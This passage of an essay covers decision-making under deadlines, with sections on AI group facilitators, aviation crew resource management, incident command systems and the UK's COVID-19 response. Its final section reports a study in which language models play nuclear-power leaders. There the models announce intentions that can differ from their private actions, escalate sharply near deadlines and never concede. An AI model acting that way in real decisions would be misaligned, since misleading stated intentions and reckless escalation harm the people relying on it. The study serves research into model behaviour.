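An AI model might be able to challenge a group without the career risk or friction with the chair that a human critic can face. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tried this with groups that had to decide whether to accept an AI system's recommendation. They used large language models as devil's advocates, which argued against either the recommendation or the majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it, without adding much to the work of deciding. This suggests that a group taking advice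 from one AI system could use another to argue against that advice.

The largest of these tests, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The facts given to each member made Myloria look best, but all the facts together favored Eldoron. Groups had ten minutes to discuss by text. Some had no help, some saw a message advising them to share information, and some had a human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a facilitator that sent a message every 90 seconds. Neither type of facilitator knew any facts about the cities.

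| Help the group received | All five members contributed a new fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by counting the points raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Written message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help, probably because it drew in quiet members. On average, 68 per cent of its messages addressed someone by name, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. But the differences in how often groups chose the best city could be due to chance. Compared with no help, the AI facilitator's true effect on that rate lies roughly between a decrease of 23 percentage points and an increase of 7, so a large benefit is unlikely.

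Many groups chose wrongly even though they had heard enough to choose correctly. Points about Myloria, which everyone had favored from the start, carried 86 per cent more weight in the final choice than points about Eldoron. Asking quiet people to speak can't correct this imbalance. A facilitator could instead have the group count the points for and against each option before anyone states a preference.

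Newer models than GPT-4o may be better facilitators, and they could also summarize what group members know. Alsobay and colleagues stopped participants from copying their facts, partly so that nobody could paste them into an AI model and ask for a summary. In a real crisis, asking a model for that summary might be the fastest way to pool what everyone knows. Officials would have to be willing to share secret or embarrassing facts with the model, and someone would still need to check its summary for errors.

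### Testing the methods against the clock

Most of these experiments can't show how the methods work under time pressure. Gallop and Bischoff gave every team 45 minutes. Alsobay and colleagues gave every group ten minutes, and their participants reported little time pressure. Comparing a method with and without a tight deadline would show whether time pressure makes it more or less useful.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment in which 48 members of an officer training program at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar outdoor challenges in small teams and under time limits. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. Cadets on an obstacle course find out within minutes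 whether a plan works, while cabinets usually have to wait longer, but the result does show that a premortem can fit into a tight schedule.

Deadlines may weaken methods that depend on one person objecting, because groups judge dissenters more harshly as a deadline approaches. A premortem might hold up better under pressure because everyone criticizes the plan at once and no one stands out, but nobody seems to have tested this. Any of these methods will probably work better early on, before people have announced the decision to anyone outside the group.

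An hour is about 2 per cent of a weekend but half of a two-hour warning. With only two hours, a leader could have people spend three minutes writing down reasons for failure, collect their probability estimates at the same time, and use the remaining time to work on the plan.

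## Crew resource management in aviation: training results and accident records

A flight crew in an emergency may have only minutes to act. Airlines prepare pilots for this with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, speak up and divide work. They adopted it after a series of crashes in which the pilots had the skill and information to land safely but did not use them well as a team.

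### Out of fuel over Portland

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard when its landing gear dropped with a thump and only one of the green lights came on. The captain told controllers at 17:12 that he had a gear problem, and the DC-8 began to circle at 5,000 feet. Corrosion had let the right gear fall freely, which broke the switch for its light. The flight engineer checked the indicators on the wings, which showed that the main gear was down and locked.

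The captain then consulted the airline's maintenance staff, who had nothing to add. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), he could have tried to land then, about half an hour before the crash. Instead he kept circling while the flight attendants prepared the passengers. He told the airline that he was "not gonna hurry the girls" and gave them no time limit.

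The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. The table combines that rate with the times and quantities in AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report.

| Time | What the crew said about fuel | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | The captain reported 7,000 pounds and planned to circle for another 15 or 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 17:46 | The first officer asked, and the flight engineer answered 5,000 pounds | 23 minutes |
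| 17:56 | The first officer asked again, and the answer was 4,000 pounds | 18 minutes |
| 18:02 | The flight engineer said they had about 3,000 pounds "and that's it" | 14 minutes |

No one on the crew calculated the figures in the last column. The flight engineer came closest at 17:50, when he warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them very low on fuel. At 18:01 the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport, but the first officer accepted a turn away from it and no one objected. The first engine failed at about 18:06, 17 miles from the airport. The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb at about 18:15, killing ten people.

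The captain does not seem to have felt hurried. He had only until the fuel ran out, but he focused on a fault that was not urgent. Being better at making decisions under time pressure would not have helped him unless someone had first made him see that time was short.

### Teaching captains to listen

NASA researchers studying how crews worked together had already counted more than 60 jet accidents between 1968 and 1976 in which breakdowns in teamwork played a significant part. In H. P. Ruffell Smith's *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (1979), airline crews flew a complete simulated flight with either a lighter or a heavier workload. Crews made more errors on average when the workload was heavier, but they differed greatly from one another. Errors did not correlate with the rise in the pilots' heart rates. How quickly crews made decisions and the order in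 which they handled problems seemed to depend on how well the captain used the available people and equipment. The study's abstract gives no figure for this relationship, so the study is better read as suggesting it than as testing it.

According to the encyclopedia article *Crew resource management*, 70 people from 32 organizations attended a NASA workshop on the problem in 1979. That June the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have airlines teach captains "participative management" and other crew members assertiveness. USAir started a program in 1979, which Sellards describes in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, and United started a more comprehensive one in 1981. Airlines later extended the training to cabin crews, and its name changed from "cockpit resource management" to "crew resource management."

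Trainers teach captains to state who will fly the aircraft, who will work on the fault, and who will watch everything else. On Flight 173 the first officer was flying, but the NTSB found that apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel.

Junior crew members learn graded assertiveness, a series of statements that become firmer if the captain does not respond. One common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The first officer of Flight 173 might have used them like this at 17:57:

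| Step | What he might have said |
|---|---|
| Probe | "How many minutes of fuel do we have?" |
| Alert | "Four thousand pounds is 18 minutes. We'll run out at about quarter past six." |
| Challenge | "We need to start the approach now, even if the cabin isn't ready." |
| Emergency | "I'm turning toward the airport and telling the controller we're short of fuel." |

The real first officer asked how much fuel they had but did not go beyond the first step until an engine was failing. The method gives a junior pilot something to say next when a hint fails. It also makes objecting a normal part of the job, which may matter most when a deadline is close.

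### Two emergencies without a procedure

At 15:16 on 19 July 1989, an engine on United Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulic systems that moved the DC-10's control surfaces. The crew had about 44 minutes before the aircraft hit the ground at Sioux City. Captain Alfred Haynes asked the others for ideas and accepted help from Dennis Fitch, a training captain who was traveling as a passenger. Fitch worked the throttles of the two remaining engines, the only way left to steer, while the flight engineer talked to maintenance staff. More than 100 people died, but almost 200 survived.

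A note printed with AVweb's reprint treats this flight as a demonstration of CRM's value, and Haynes also credited the training. Nobody can know what an untrained crew would have done, but a captain who refused advice from a passenger would probably have had a harder time.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese less than three minutes after its crew received takeoff clearance at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) times these events to the second.

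| Time | Seconds after the birds hit | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:11 | 0 | |
| 15:27:21 | 10 | The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity |
| 15:27:28 | 17 | Sullenberger, now flying, called for the checklist |
| 15:27:50 | 39 | The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, began reading it |
| 15:28:05 | 54 | Sullenberger turned down a runway at LaGuardia and mentioned the Hudson River |
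| 15:29:11 | 120 | He told the passengers to brace |
| 15:29:28 | 137 | He told the controller they would land in the river |
| 15:29:44 | 153 | Skiles reported that the engines had not restarted, and Sullenberger asked for the flaps |
| 15:30:43 | 212 | The aircraft touched down on the Hudson |

All 155 people aboard US Airways Flight 1549 survived its landing on the Hudson River in 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger and First Officer Jeffrey Skiles had met for the first time on that four-day trip, and Skiles had only 37 hours in this type of aircraft, but each knew his part. Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land. With less than half a minute left, Sullenberger asked, "Got any ideas?" and Skiles answered, "Actually not." Sullenberger later said they had no time to discuss every decision and had to rely on listening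 to and watching each other.

The checklist suited the situation poorly because Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have much more time. It ran to three pages, and the pilots got through about a third of it without reaching the instructions for landing on water. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to restart, because he could not tell how badly the birds had damaged them. Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit on his own judgment, long before that step came up in the checklist, and this kept the plane's stall protection working. The NTSB recommended shorter checklists for low altitudes and exit points that send a crew straight to the steps they still have time for.

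Stress affected Sullenberger as well. He believed he was holding the best gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was well below it for most of the descent, so the aircraft hit the water harder, which damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the error partly to workload. It also considered it lucky that the aircraft carried rafts the rules did not require for that route and that rescuers were close by.

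### What 35 seconds cost

To test whether Flight 1549 could have reached a runway, investigators briefed pilots fully on what would happen, then had them fly the emergency in a simulator and turn toward an airport as soon as the engines failed.

| Runway | Immediate turns that ended in a landing |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
| Teterboro, New Jersey | 1 of 2 |
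| Total | 8 of 15 |

Real pilots need time to notice what has happened and decide what to do. When investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for this, the one pilot who tried to reach runway 13 failed. That single run is weak evidence, because two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway had also failed.

The checklist's glide figures support this result. The aircraft could glide about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height, or about seven miles in a straight line from 2,800 feet. One end of LaGuardia's runways was 4.5 miles behind it. At the checklist's average descent rate of 1,600 feet a minute, a 35-second delay would use up about 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of glide, while carrying the aircraft farther away. That would leave 4.7 miles of glide to cover more than 4.5 miles, before counting the height lost in the turn.

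Sullenberger called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice," because an aircraft that fell short would come down in the city with no other place to land. In simulations, even pilots who knew the situation in advance reached a runway only about half the time. The simulations are a good safeguard against hindsight because they include a delayed turn, which gives some idea of what was possible for Sullenberger, as well as immediate turns, which show what was possible for a pilot who already knew the answer.

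### The wrong engine

CRM does not prevent every error in a trained crew. On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Flight 235 had just taken off from Taipei when a warning sounded. A faulty signal had stopped the right propeller from producing thrust. The aircraft could still climb on its left engine, but within seconds the captain said he would reduce power on that engine. The other pilot told him to wait and cross-check, but the captain went ahead and later shut the left engine down. He realized his mistake only shortly before the aircraft crashed into a river, about two minutes after the warning. The crash killed 43 of the 58 people aboard.

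The other pilot had spoken up, as CRM teaches, but he did not persist, and the captain did not stop. Taiwan's investigators also blamed the crew for skipping the steps for identifying which engine has failed. The aircraft could still climb, so taking a few seconds for those steps would have done little harm, whereas Flight 1549 would have lost some of its remaining height in that time. Pilots therefore need to learn which emergencies leave time for a check, as well as how to make one.

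### From classroom to accident rate

Airlines and air forces had already invested heavily in CRM when Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) remarked that people had been asking since the 1979 workshop whether it worked. Researchers usually evaluate it at four levels: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently, and whether flying became safer.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training in 2001. Trainees generally liked the courses, and most studies found some gain in learning or behavior, but the reviewers could not establish an effect on safety. Their 2006 update, covering 28 more studies, found more mixed results for learning and behavior and still no clear answer on safety. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled the 16 studies that met their standards and found large effects on attitudes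 and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. Observers often rate behavior in simulators, where crews know they are being watched, so these effects may be smaller on ordinary flights.

Fatal accidents are too rare to establish whether CRM training prevents them. If untrained crews had one fatal accident per million flights and CRM halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 50 million flights by untrained crews and another 50 million by trained crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Nearly every major airline was teaching CRM before that many flights could be collected, which left no untrained group for comparison.

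Airline accident rates have fallen a great deal since the 1970s, but over the same decades engines became more reliable, simulators became more realistic, and aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other traffic. Flight 1549 had both kinds of warning, along with computers that prevented a stall. CRM probably deserves some of the credit for the decline because it addresses a cause of accidents that investigators found repeatedly, but the accident rate can't show how much.

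### Surgical teams

The effects of CRM training are easier to measure in hospitals, because far more patients die after surgery than passengers die in crashes. The US Veterans Health Administration began giving surgical teams training based on CRM, including briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues published a comparison of 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet received it.

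| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | −18% |
| Hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | −7% |

Mortality also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the program, which suggests that the training helped. But the hospitals were not assigned at random. The trained hospitals started with higher mortality and ended at the same rate as the others, so some of their larger improvement may be a return to normal after a bad year.

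Surgical checklists have a mixed record. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted a World Health Organization checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent, but their study had no comparison group. When David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario in 2014, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. A Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments one at a time, in random order, found a large drop in complications.

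One explanation for these differences is that a team can complete the checklist without talking to one another. The habits that make a checklist useful also take time to teach, and Ontario's hospitals had little time to learn to use theirs. Their death rate was also already low.

### What other crisis teams lack

Airline pilots rehearse far more often than the people who handle most other crises. US Airways gave its pilots three days of refresher training a year, including simulator sessions. Skiles had qualified on the A320 two weeks before the accident and said this helped him find the right checklist at once. The operators at Fukushima Daiichi had no such practice with Unit 1's condenser.

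Pilots can rehearse emergencies because engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft fails and write a procedure for each. The engine checklist showed that this knowledge has gaps, but an A320 behaves much the same from one flight to the next. Rival governments and new technologies are less predictable, so a checklist for dealing with them can list whom to call and what to ask, but not the answer.

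Everyone in a cockpit wants to land safely, and they will probably share the same fate. A first officer has no reason to hide a low fuel reading from the captain. In other crises, ministers and agencies are often rivals, and the buyer and seller of a failing bank want opposite terms. Teaching people to speak up helps when they are silent out of deference, but it does much less when silence serves their interests.

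A team that has never rehearsed can still divide the work this way. Its leader can assign one person to track the deadline and say aloud how much time is left and which options will disappear first. That person should have no other part in the discussion, because the crew of Flight 173 kept talking about the landing gear even though they all knew roughly how much fuel they had.

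## Incident command systems and standing crisis organizations

A leader can assign roles on the spot to a crew of three, but can hardly do so for several hundred people from a dozen organizations who have never worked together. California's firefighters had this problem in the autumn of 1970, when wildfires killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Agencies that came to help used different names for the same equipment and often could not reach one another by radio. Some supervisors had far more crews than they could track, and the agencies had no written shared objectives. Congress paid the US Forest Service to work with California's state and local fire departments on the problem. Over the next decade they developed the incident command system (ICS), a standard set of roles and reporting lines that any agency can staff at the start of an emergency.

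### How the system works

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets the objectives and approves the plan |
| Operations | Directs the crews |
| Planning | Tracks the situation and drafts the plan for the next shift |
| Logistics | Finds fuel, food, radios and places to sleep |
| Finance and administration | Records hours, contracts and costs |
| Safety, information and liaison officers | Stop dangerous work, talk to the public, and deal with other agencies |

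Under the incident command system (ICS), each supervisor should direct three to seven people, ideally about five. If 100 fire engines answered a call and each reported to the commander for 30 seconds, one round of reports would take 50 minutes. ICS groups the engines into 20 strike teams of five. The team leaders report to four division supervisors, who report to one operations chief, so nobody has to listen to more than five people.

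When a fire crosses a jurisdictional boundary, the agencies responsible for each side form a unified command. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and give orders through a single operations chief, so crews don't receive conflicting instructions. Each agency keeps its legal authority. The commanders write new objectives for each operational period, which usually lasts 12 or 24 hours.

The first officer on the scene does every job until someone arrives to take one over. An invented brush fire shows how quickly the organization can grow:

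| Time | The fire | The organization |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 10 acres | The captain of the first engine takes command by radio and asks for more engines |
| 14:20 | 60 acres | A battalion chief hears the captain's briefing, takes command, and gives the captain the left side of the fire |
| 15:15 | 400 acres, 30 engines | The chief appoints an operations chief and a safety officer, and sends new engines to a waiting area |
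| 16:30 | 1,500 acres, entering a national forest and nearing a town | A Forest Service officer and the sheriff join a unified command, and planning and logistics staff start work |
| 18:00 | Still spreading | The commanders write objectives for the night, such as keeping the highway open until 22:00 |
| 20:00 | Slowing as the air cools | Night crews receive the written plan and relieve the day crews |

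As the fire shrinks, commanders send crews home and close the sections they no longer need, until one captain may again be doing every job. Written objectives help when communication fails. A supervisor who loses radio contact at 21:00 still knows that the highway must stay open for another hour and can work out how to keep it open.

### Where it works

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied a large California fire department that used the incident command system (ICS) and found that it stayed quite flexible under threat despite its fixed hierarchy. Officers added and dropped parts of the structure as a fire changed, and moved people between roles. They let whoever knew most about a problem make decisions about it, even someone of low rank. If an attack failed, crews could withdraw, regroup and start again with a different organization. Leaders also accepted improvisation as long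 as it served the commander's objectives and did not endanger other crews. Everyone knew the standard roles well enough to notice when someone departed from them.

This is good evidence that a hierarchy can leave room for improvisation, but it comes from one department whose members had trained together for years. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006) examined more varied conditions by studying federal urban search and rescue teams in nine disasters. They concluded that ICS works best when the people using it already belong to a community, the work is routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerge. Large disasters draw in neighbors, volunteers, churches and companies that have no place on the organization chart. The researchers doubted that the federal government could make ICS work as a general method for managing disasters, although it had required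 state and local agencies since 2004 to adopt the system as a condition of preparedness grants.

Donald Moynihan compared five emergencies in which responders used, or were supposed to use, the incident command system (ICS). After the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, the Arlington County fire department led a unified command with federal agencies whose staff it already knew from joint exercises. In the poultry disease outbreak that began in California in 2002, many of the veterinarians and officials had never used ICS. They learned it on the job from people who had used it before, and eradicated the disease in under a year.

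Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. Investigators found that many officials had little or no training in the incident command system. Federal, state and city leaders never formed an effective unified command. Louisiana's governor declined a White House proposal to put the National Guard and active-duty soldiers under one commander, so the two forces worked under separate chains of command. The Coast Guard, which gives its crews wide freedom to act, rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people.

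Supporters of ICS can point to Katrina as an example of what happens without it. They also have a sound argument for using it in any emergency, because someone always has to plan, find supplies and watch for danger. Critics reply that a chart of roles doesn't settle who is in charge when officials distrust one another or disagree about the law. They also argue that a system that works only after years of joint training is of little use as a national response to unexpected emergencies.

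Both arguments are reasonable, and much of the difference between them depends on how much time responders have. The poultry officials had months to learn their roles and get to know one another, while responders in New Orleans had a few days. A newcomer can understand the chart in an afternoon, but trust and practiced habits take much longer, so prior training matters most in the shortest emergencies. All of this evidence comes from case studies. Nobody has compared similar disasters with and without ICS in a way that would show how many lives it saves.

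### COBR and SAGE

ICS organizes work in the field, while national governments need a place to decide the country's response. In Britain, ministers and officials from the affected departments meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. One department normally leads on each kind of emergency, and the government uses COBR when the effects are major, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

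In the UK, scientific advice comes from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members change with the emergency. It gives ministers a single consensus view and does not make policy. Baroness Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, examined its work in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). SAGE was designed for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

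Hallett judged that SAGE worked well under great pressure, but its connections to the rest of government were weaker. In mid-March 2020, ministers set up new committees, and until May it was unclear how scientific advice reached them. At first, the disease modelers and the behavioral scientists had no links with each other. Wales was absent from the first meetings because the adviser invited to represent it did not cover health. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until 27 April, after the scientist who set it up returned from sick leave.

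Reaching consensus also took time. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die on 11 February 2020. The government's modeling committee, which wanted estimates from several independent groups to compare, did not report a consensus figure until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. Ferguson was defending his own group's work, and independent checks do catch errors. But the committee could have passed on the early estimate with a warning that it was unconfirmed.

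### A lost month

In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month." Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus, and they had signs that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until 2 March.

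The governments had time to act in February but did not feel it running out, much like the captain of Flight 173. Assurances that Britain was well prepared made this worse, and limited testing hid how far the virus had spread. Scientists caused some of the delay. According to the BBC, the Inquiry concluded that containment had failed by 12 March. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment before the World Health Organization recognized a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach.

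On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Hallett accepts that ministers had no real choice by then, but blames them for getting into that position. She argues that if they had introduced the advice sooner, they would have had time to see whether it was enough, and might have needed a shorter lockdown or none. Instead, they had to decide before they could see the results, because most people infected on 16 March would not have reached a hospital by 23 March. An early, reversible step would have given them that information and slowed the virus. None of the four governments had planned how to impose a lockdown or how to end one.

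Hallett also found that the UK government lacked a strong enough structure for making decisions over a long crisis, largely bypassed the Cabinet, and had a "toxic and chaotic culture" at its center. Ministers did not give SAGE clear objectives, and the slogan "following the science" gave the false impression that scientists were making the decisions.

Time pressure is harder to blame for the autumn decisions, because the governments then had better data and months of warning. The table draws on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

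| Government | Who decided | Response to rising cases in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | The Cabinet was often sidelined | Weak restrictions, then a lockdown on 5 November |
| Wales | The whole Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Advice to do more on 5 October, a two-week "firebreak" from 23 October |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Quick, strict local measures and no nationwide autumn lockdown |
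| Northern Ireland | An executive divided by party | Four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, against advice for six |

Wales had the most inclusive process of the four UK governments, yet it also had the highest age-adjusted death rate from August to December. Scotland's small group acted sooner, although Hallett criticized it for excluding ministers and advisers. The comparison suggests that a cabinet can consult widely and still act too late, but four governments are too few to show that wider consultation slowed decisions or that acting sooner explains the difference in deaths.

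### How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have avoided

The Inquiry estimated that imposing the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from Ferguson's evidence and from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

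| Start of lockdown | Estimated first-wave deaths in England | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week mattered so much because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which means they multiplied 3.2 to 3.7 times in a week. Starting every measure a week earlier would have stopped the same growth when the epidemic was roughly 30 per cent of the size. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports a similar result from a second model, in which starting a week earlier reduces confirmed cases by 74 per cent, leads to about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and shortens the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

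In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary hid the uncertainty in its figure of 23,000 by saying that modeling had "established" it. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that his scenario moved the advice of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of introducing both sooner, and the share due to the legal order alone is unknown. Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in a letter of the same title that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding, which also rested on other evidence, that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

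The most serious challenge is to the claim that the lockdown turned the epidemic around. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) used the dates of deaths to estimate when people were infected. Wood found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full lockdown began on 24 March, and that they started to fall in Sweden, which had no such lockdown, only a day or two later. Knock and colleagues call lockdown by far the most effective measure, but if Wood is right, they underestimate the effect of the advice and people's own caution. Wood's result doesn't show how fast infections would have kept falling without a lockdown. It does fit Hallett's argument that milder measures, taken sooner, might have been enough.

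Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the whole response may have cost too much. They use an upper limit of 300,000 lives saved, at about ten years each, and a conservative cost of £1 trillion. That comes to about £333,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service normally accepts for a new treatment. This is a strong reason to examine the costs of lockdowns, which Hallett also says ministers did not scrutinize enough. But it does little to justify waiting another week in March, because an earlier lockdown could have been shorter. Knock and colleagues warn, however, that locking down earlier might have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

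Two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have behaved, but this is true of any estimate of what would have happened. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) also reports their complaint that the modeling was not a peer-reviewed study, but Knock and colleagues had published theirs in a scientific journal in 2021. There is good evidence that acting a week sooner would have saved many lives in the first wave, but much weaker evidence on whether the number was closer to 10,000 or 30,000.

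### What governments have built and cut since

Britain has reorganized much of its crisis management. In 2025 the government merged the unit that ran COBR with the staff who worked on long-term preparedness (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). It also wrote the Cabinet Office's leading role into the Amber Book, its central guide to managing crises (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials now have a plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take over from the lead department, according to a UK Government update. Such thresholds might have helped in February 2020, when nobody had decided in advance what should trigger the prime minister's involvement.

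The government has also practiced more. Since 2023 its crisis management program has trained more than 4,500 civil servants, including over 155 of the most senior. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, involved national, devolved and local bodies over three main days. Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016 an earlier pandemic exercise, Cygnus, showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe outbreak, and much of the follow-up work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

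The National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 tested whether the government could do what its worst-case scenarios would require. It covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated red team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how rigorously the team challenged the results or which gaps it found. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with the systemic findings, and plans independent panels to examine preparations for the most serious risks.

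Assessing capabilities has an advantage over ranking risks, because a government that can quickly trace contacts or move patients can use those skills against a disease it did not predict. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. But the list of capabilities still depends on which scenarios planners choose. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) based an earlier list on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. The paper proposes a similar exercise for AI emergencies.

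The Government Accountability Office reported that FEMA's workforce fell from about 25,800 to 23,350 between January and June 2025. In March the agency suspended in-person classes at the National Fire Academy, which trains local fire officers. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, also began requiring her personal approval for spending above $100,000, a limit that sending almost any large rescue team would exceed. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas that July, FEMA officials told CNN that this rule had delayed search and rescue teams for more than 72 hours. The department disputed this and said other federal rescuers had gone in immediately. Whatever delay it caused, the rule required approval from the top when ICS would have the people nearest the emergency start work with the authority they already have.

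## AI decisions under deadlines: simulations, real cases and preparedness plans

Officials in future crises will probably have AI models available, and some of those crises will be about AI itself. Researchers have begun to study how the models behave close to a deadline and how people use their advice. Governments and AI companies have also made a few decisions about AI within hours or days, but much less is publicly known about these than about the Cuban missile crisis or the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

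### Language models in a nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. (He is not the psychologist Payne who timed students choosing among gambles.) Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games in all.

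On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a number that the models did not see, such as 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the scenarios for the other 12 set a deadline.

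| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Median peak escalation without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | About 850 | About 850 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | Varied widely | Varied widely |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. Its written assessment described GPT-5.2's earlier failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a small one, in any game.

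A deadline can make escalation attractive even to a leader who has plenty of time to think. Suppose a leader values a win at 100, a loss at 0 and a nuclear war at −200. An extreme threat has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, and otherwise leads to a loss, so its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20. If the leader is behind but has a 30 per cent chance of recovering to win later, holding back is worth 30 and is the better choice. On the last turn the leader can no longer recover, so holding back is worth 0 and the threat becomes the better choice.

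The models went through the same steps on every turn whether or not the game had a deadline, so the results reveal little about hurried thinking. They are relevant to decisions made when an option is about to disappear, as when McNamara said that any strike on Cuba had to come before the missiles were ready. A government that sets a deadline for an opponent has good reason to leave that opponent an outcome better than certain defeat.

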